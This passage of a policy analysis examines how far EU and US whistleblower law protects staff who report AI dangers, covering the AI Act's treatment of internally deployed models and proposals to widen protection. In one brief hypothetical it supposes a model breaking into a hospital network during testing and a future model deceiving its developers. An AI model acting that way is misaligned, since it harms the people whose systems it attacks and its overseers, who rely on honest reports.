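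The clause on defeating a law's purpose still requires a rule for the company to evade. A whistleblower might argue that the AI Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so any serious danger from AI defeats its purpose. A court probably wouldn't accept this argument. The Directive's preamble links the clause to "abusive practices" that appear formally lawful, and if every danger counted, there would be little point in listing the laws the Directive covers.

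Some countries may lack even this narrow protection. The European Pirate Party cited the Commission's 2024 report on the Directive, which found that several member states had defined breaches too restrictively, in particular by leaving out conduct that defeats a rule's purpose.

### Three concerns at an AI company

Koivula and Koch give the example of weak cybersecurity at a company whose model poses systemic risks. This is an easy case because it breaches Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Directive has covered reports of such breaches since August 2026.

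Dangers from models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. Companies may use a model internally for months before they release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and some models help to build their successors. Staff may therefore encounter a danger well before the public does. Koivula and Koch thought it was unclear whether risks "arising solely from internal deployment" would qualify for protection. They didn't explain why, but Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examined the underlying problem that the AI Act may not apply to such models at all.

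The difficulty comes from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A system, such as a coding agent, is a model together with the software and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but to a general-purpose model only once the company has placed it on the market. On a quick reading, a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without having any duties under Article 55.

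Pistillo argued that this reading would exempt few internal models. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If a company built a coding agent on its own model and gave it to its Dublin staff, the rules for general-purpose models would apply to that model.

The company would have several replies:

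- **Internal processes.** Recital 97 also exempts models for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, its next sentence insists that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
- **Scientific research.** The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo read this narrowly, so that it wouldn't cover an agent that helps to build the next commercial model, but acknowledged that the boundary is blurry.
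- **Early testing.** The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. An employee who saw a danger in an early experiment would have a weaker case than one who saw it in a tool that colleagues used every day.
- **Location.** If only staff in San Francisco use the agent, the Act may not apply. It might still apply if the company sends the agent's output to staff in the EU and they use it.

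Pistillo concluded that the Act's application to internal deployment "remains an open question". That may be a bigger problem for the AI Office, which needs actual legal power over the model, than for the whistleblower, who needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applies. Pistillo's analysis would help to show such grounds. So would the Commission's own guidelines, which, according to Pistillo, list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. A court could therefore protect an employee for reporting an internal model even if the AI Office turned out to have no authority over it.

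Whistleblowers are in the weakest position when no rule addresses the danger. For the most advanced models, this is probably rarer than it sounds, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks in general. If a released model had a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen, an employee could report that the company had failed to assess it.

The gap is bigger for smaller models that fall below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one of these models can give novices substantial help with making a biological weapon. Its developer has no duty under Article 55 to assess that risk. The AI Office would want to know about it, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the largest ones. But an employee who reported the danger might not be reporting a breach, and so might not be protected under the Directive.

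National law could protect the employee. France protects people who report a threat to the general interest, and Ireland protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety. Neither country requires the danger to be illegal. But the national law may protect only reports to a national authority and not those to the AI Office, so the employee would do well to ask a lawyer.

### The case for covering more harms and more people

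AIWI publicised work on gaps in EU protection before the tool opened. In August 2025, its newsletter carried *Internal Warnings, Public Stakes: Strengthening AI Whistleblower Protections in the EU*, which Jakub Kryś wrote during a policy fellowship. AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy* describes the organisation's role as editorial.

The European Pirate Party has since argued for much wider protection. In its response to the Commission's consultation on the Directive, it called Article 87 of the AI Act "a meaningful step" that "does not close the gap". It was worried about AI systems below the Act's risk thresholds and uses of data that comply with the Act but undermine fundamental rights. The party's *Speaking Up In The Age of AI* also raised risks that appear early in development, such as biased data or flawed testing.

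The party asked the Commission to extend the Directive to harms from AI systems, algorithmic decisions and large-scale biometric surveillance. It also wanted protection for people who report lawful conduct that conflicts with fundamental rights.

A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants shows why the party has a point. The AI Act's main rules for such tools don't apply yet. Age discrimination may already be illegal, but the Directive's list of covered fields doesn't include discrimination or employment law. That list is set out in *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026), by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups. An employee who knew about the bias might have to look for a data protection breach to report instead.

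The party overstated the problem when it wrote that someone who reports a discriminatory AI system has "no clear path" to protection, because data protection law will often apply when software makes decisions about people. Its remedy is also vague, because it didn't define "AI system harms". One of its examples was a platform whose algorithms suppress lawful speech. People disagree about when moderation becomes suppression, so courts would have to decide which complaints deserved protection.

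The party also pointed out that researchers, auditors and civil society groups help to find AI risks but "are not always fully protected". The Directive covers information that people acquire through their work, so an auditor on contract to an AI company would normally qualify. An academic who tests a public chatbot with no connection to its developer might not. The developer could close the academic's account or threaten to sue, but the Directive's ban on retaliation mainly covers harm at work.

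NEIWA reported that some public authorities in its network also want to cover people who learn of breaches outside their work. Its submission to the evaluation includes a proposal to protect anyone who has information about a violation. That would help the academic only if the Directive covered the subject of the report.

### A test based on danger

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, praised the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They did not propose adding this test to the Directive.

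They preferred it to the one in California's SB 53, which protects warnings about dangers only if the risk is catastrophic. The table compares how the laws treat a danger that would probably injure ten people but breaks no law.

| Law | What the worker must reasonably believe | Would it protect a warning about ten likely injuries? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive | There is a breach of a covered EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose | No |
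| SB 53 | There is a danger from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a breach of SB 53 | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | There is a substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law | Probably |

The main advantage is that an employee can report a danger without first finding a law that forbids it. Sayidali and colleagues gave the example of the Hugging Face incident, where it is unclear whether current US law would have protected an employee who foresaw the hack and warned the government. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the same argument in a 2024 open letter. As quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute, they wrote that many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

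*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warned that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and nobody knows exactly what harm powerful AI might do or when. It cited a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

US courts have some experience with the phrase, which has long been part of the law that protects federal employees. In the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who lost her job after telling a newspaper that her force was dangerously understaffed, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. All three factors would favour an engineer who had watched a model break into a hospital's network during a test. If the engineer instead feared that some future model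 might deceive its developers, only the seriousness of the harm would strongly support the claim.

The proposed Act would make this easier by requiring only a reasonable belief in the danger, not proof. An employee would still have to guess how a judge would later see a technical dispute, whereas someone relying on the Directive can at least ask a lawyer whether it covers the law in question.

Another option would be to protect people who report that their company has broken its own safety policy. LawAI opposed making this a condition of protection when a draft report on AI policy in California seemed to suggest it. Under such a rule, a company could reduce its exposure to whistleblowers by adopting a weaker policy, or none.

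AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) also recommended explicit protection for people who raise concerns as part of their job. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was just doing their work and wasn't a whistleblower. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), found that the US bill already met most of the requirements for a strong law, but proposed five categories of changes.

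### Should the EU reopen the Directive?

When the Commission evaluates the Directive, it must report on whether to extend the Directive's scope, which gives it a chance to consider wider protection. Organisations that support whistleblowers disagree about whether the scope should be extended.

NEIWA wanted the Directive to cover serious wrongdoing more broadly, including breaches of national law but not personal grievances. It argued that people often can't tell whether the current list covers their concern, and that this uncertainty discourages them from reporting. It gave the example of workplace health and safety, which the list leaves out. The main text of its submission doesn't mention AI, and covering more laws wouldn't necessarily help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The Pirate Party's proposal would help such a person. Its response discusses AI at length but mentions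 the AI Office's tool only in its list of references.

In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, Nowers and Terracol (2026) argued against reopening the Directive. They wrote the paper for the Whistleblowing International Network, which connects civil society groups that support whistleblowers, and it covers only the Directive, not AI or the tool. They agreed that the Directive's scope has gaps, but thought poor national laws and weak enforcement did more harm. They also expected businesses to use a revision to weaken the rules, for example by raising the threshold for mandatory internal reporting channels from 50 employees to 250. An AI start-up with 100 staff would then no longer need such a channel.

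They preferred clearer guidance, more legal action against member states whose laws fall short, and more money for organisations that help whistleblowers. These measures would help some people who report AI risks. If the Commission forced countries to cover conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, for instance, employees there could report evasions of the AI Act more safely. But enforcement can't make a country protect reports that the Directive doesn't cover, such as the one about the small but dangerous model.

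Nowers and Terracol's political worry is a good reason to be cautious about reopening the Directive, but there are other ways to widen protection. They supported targeted improvements to national laws, and more countries could follow France and Ireland in protecting reports of dangers that break no law. EU legislators can also extend the Directive through other laws, as they did with Article 87. National changes would leave protection uneven across countries but wouldn't put the existing EU minimum at risk.

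The Commission was due to complete the evaluation by the end of 2026, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*. Nowers and Terracol reported that an initial call for evidence drew 74 submissions, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers. The EESC consulted 84 organisations for its own contribution. Forty completed its questionnaire, and 26 of these had worked on whistleblowing cases since their countries adopted the Directive. The EESC's summary of the fields they mentioned ranges from labour law to food safety but doesn't include AI.
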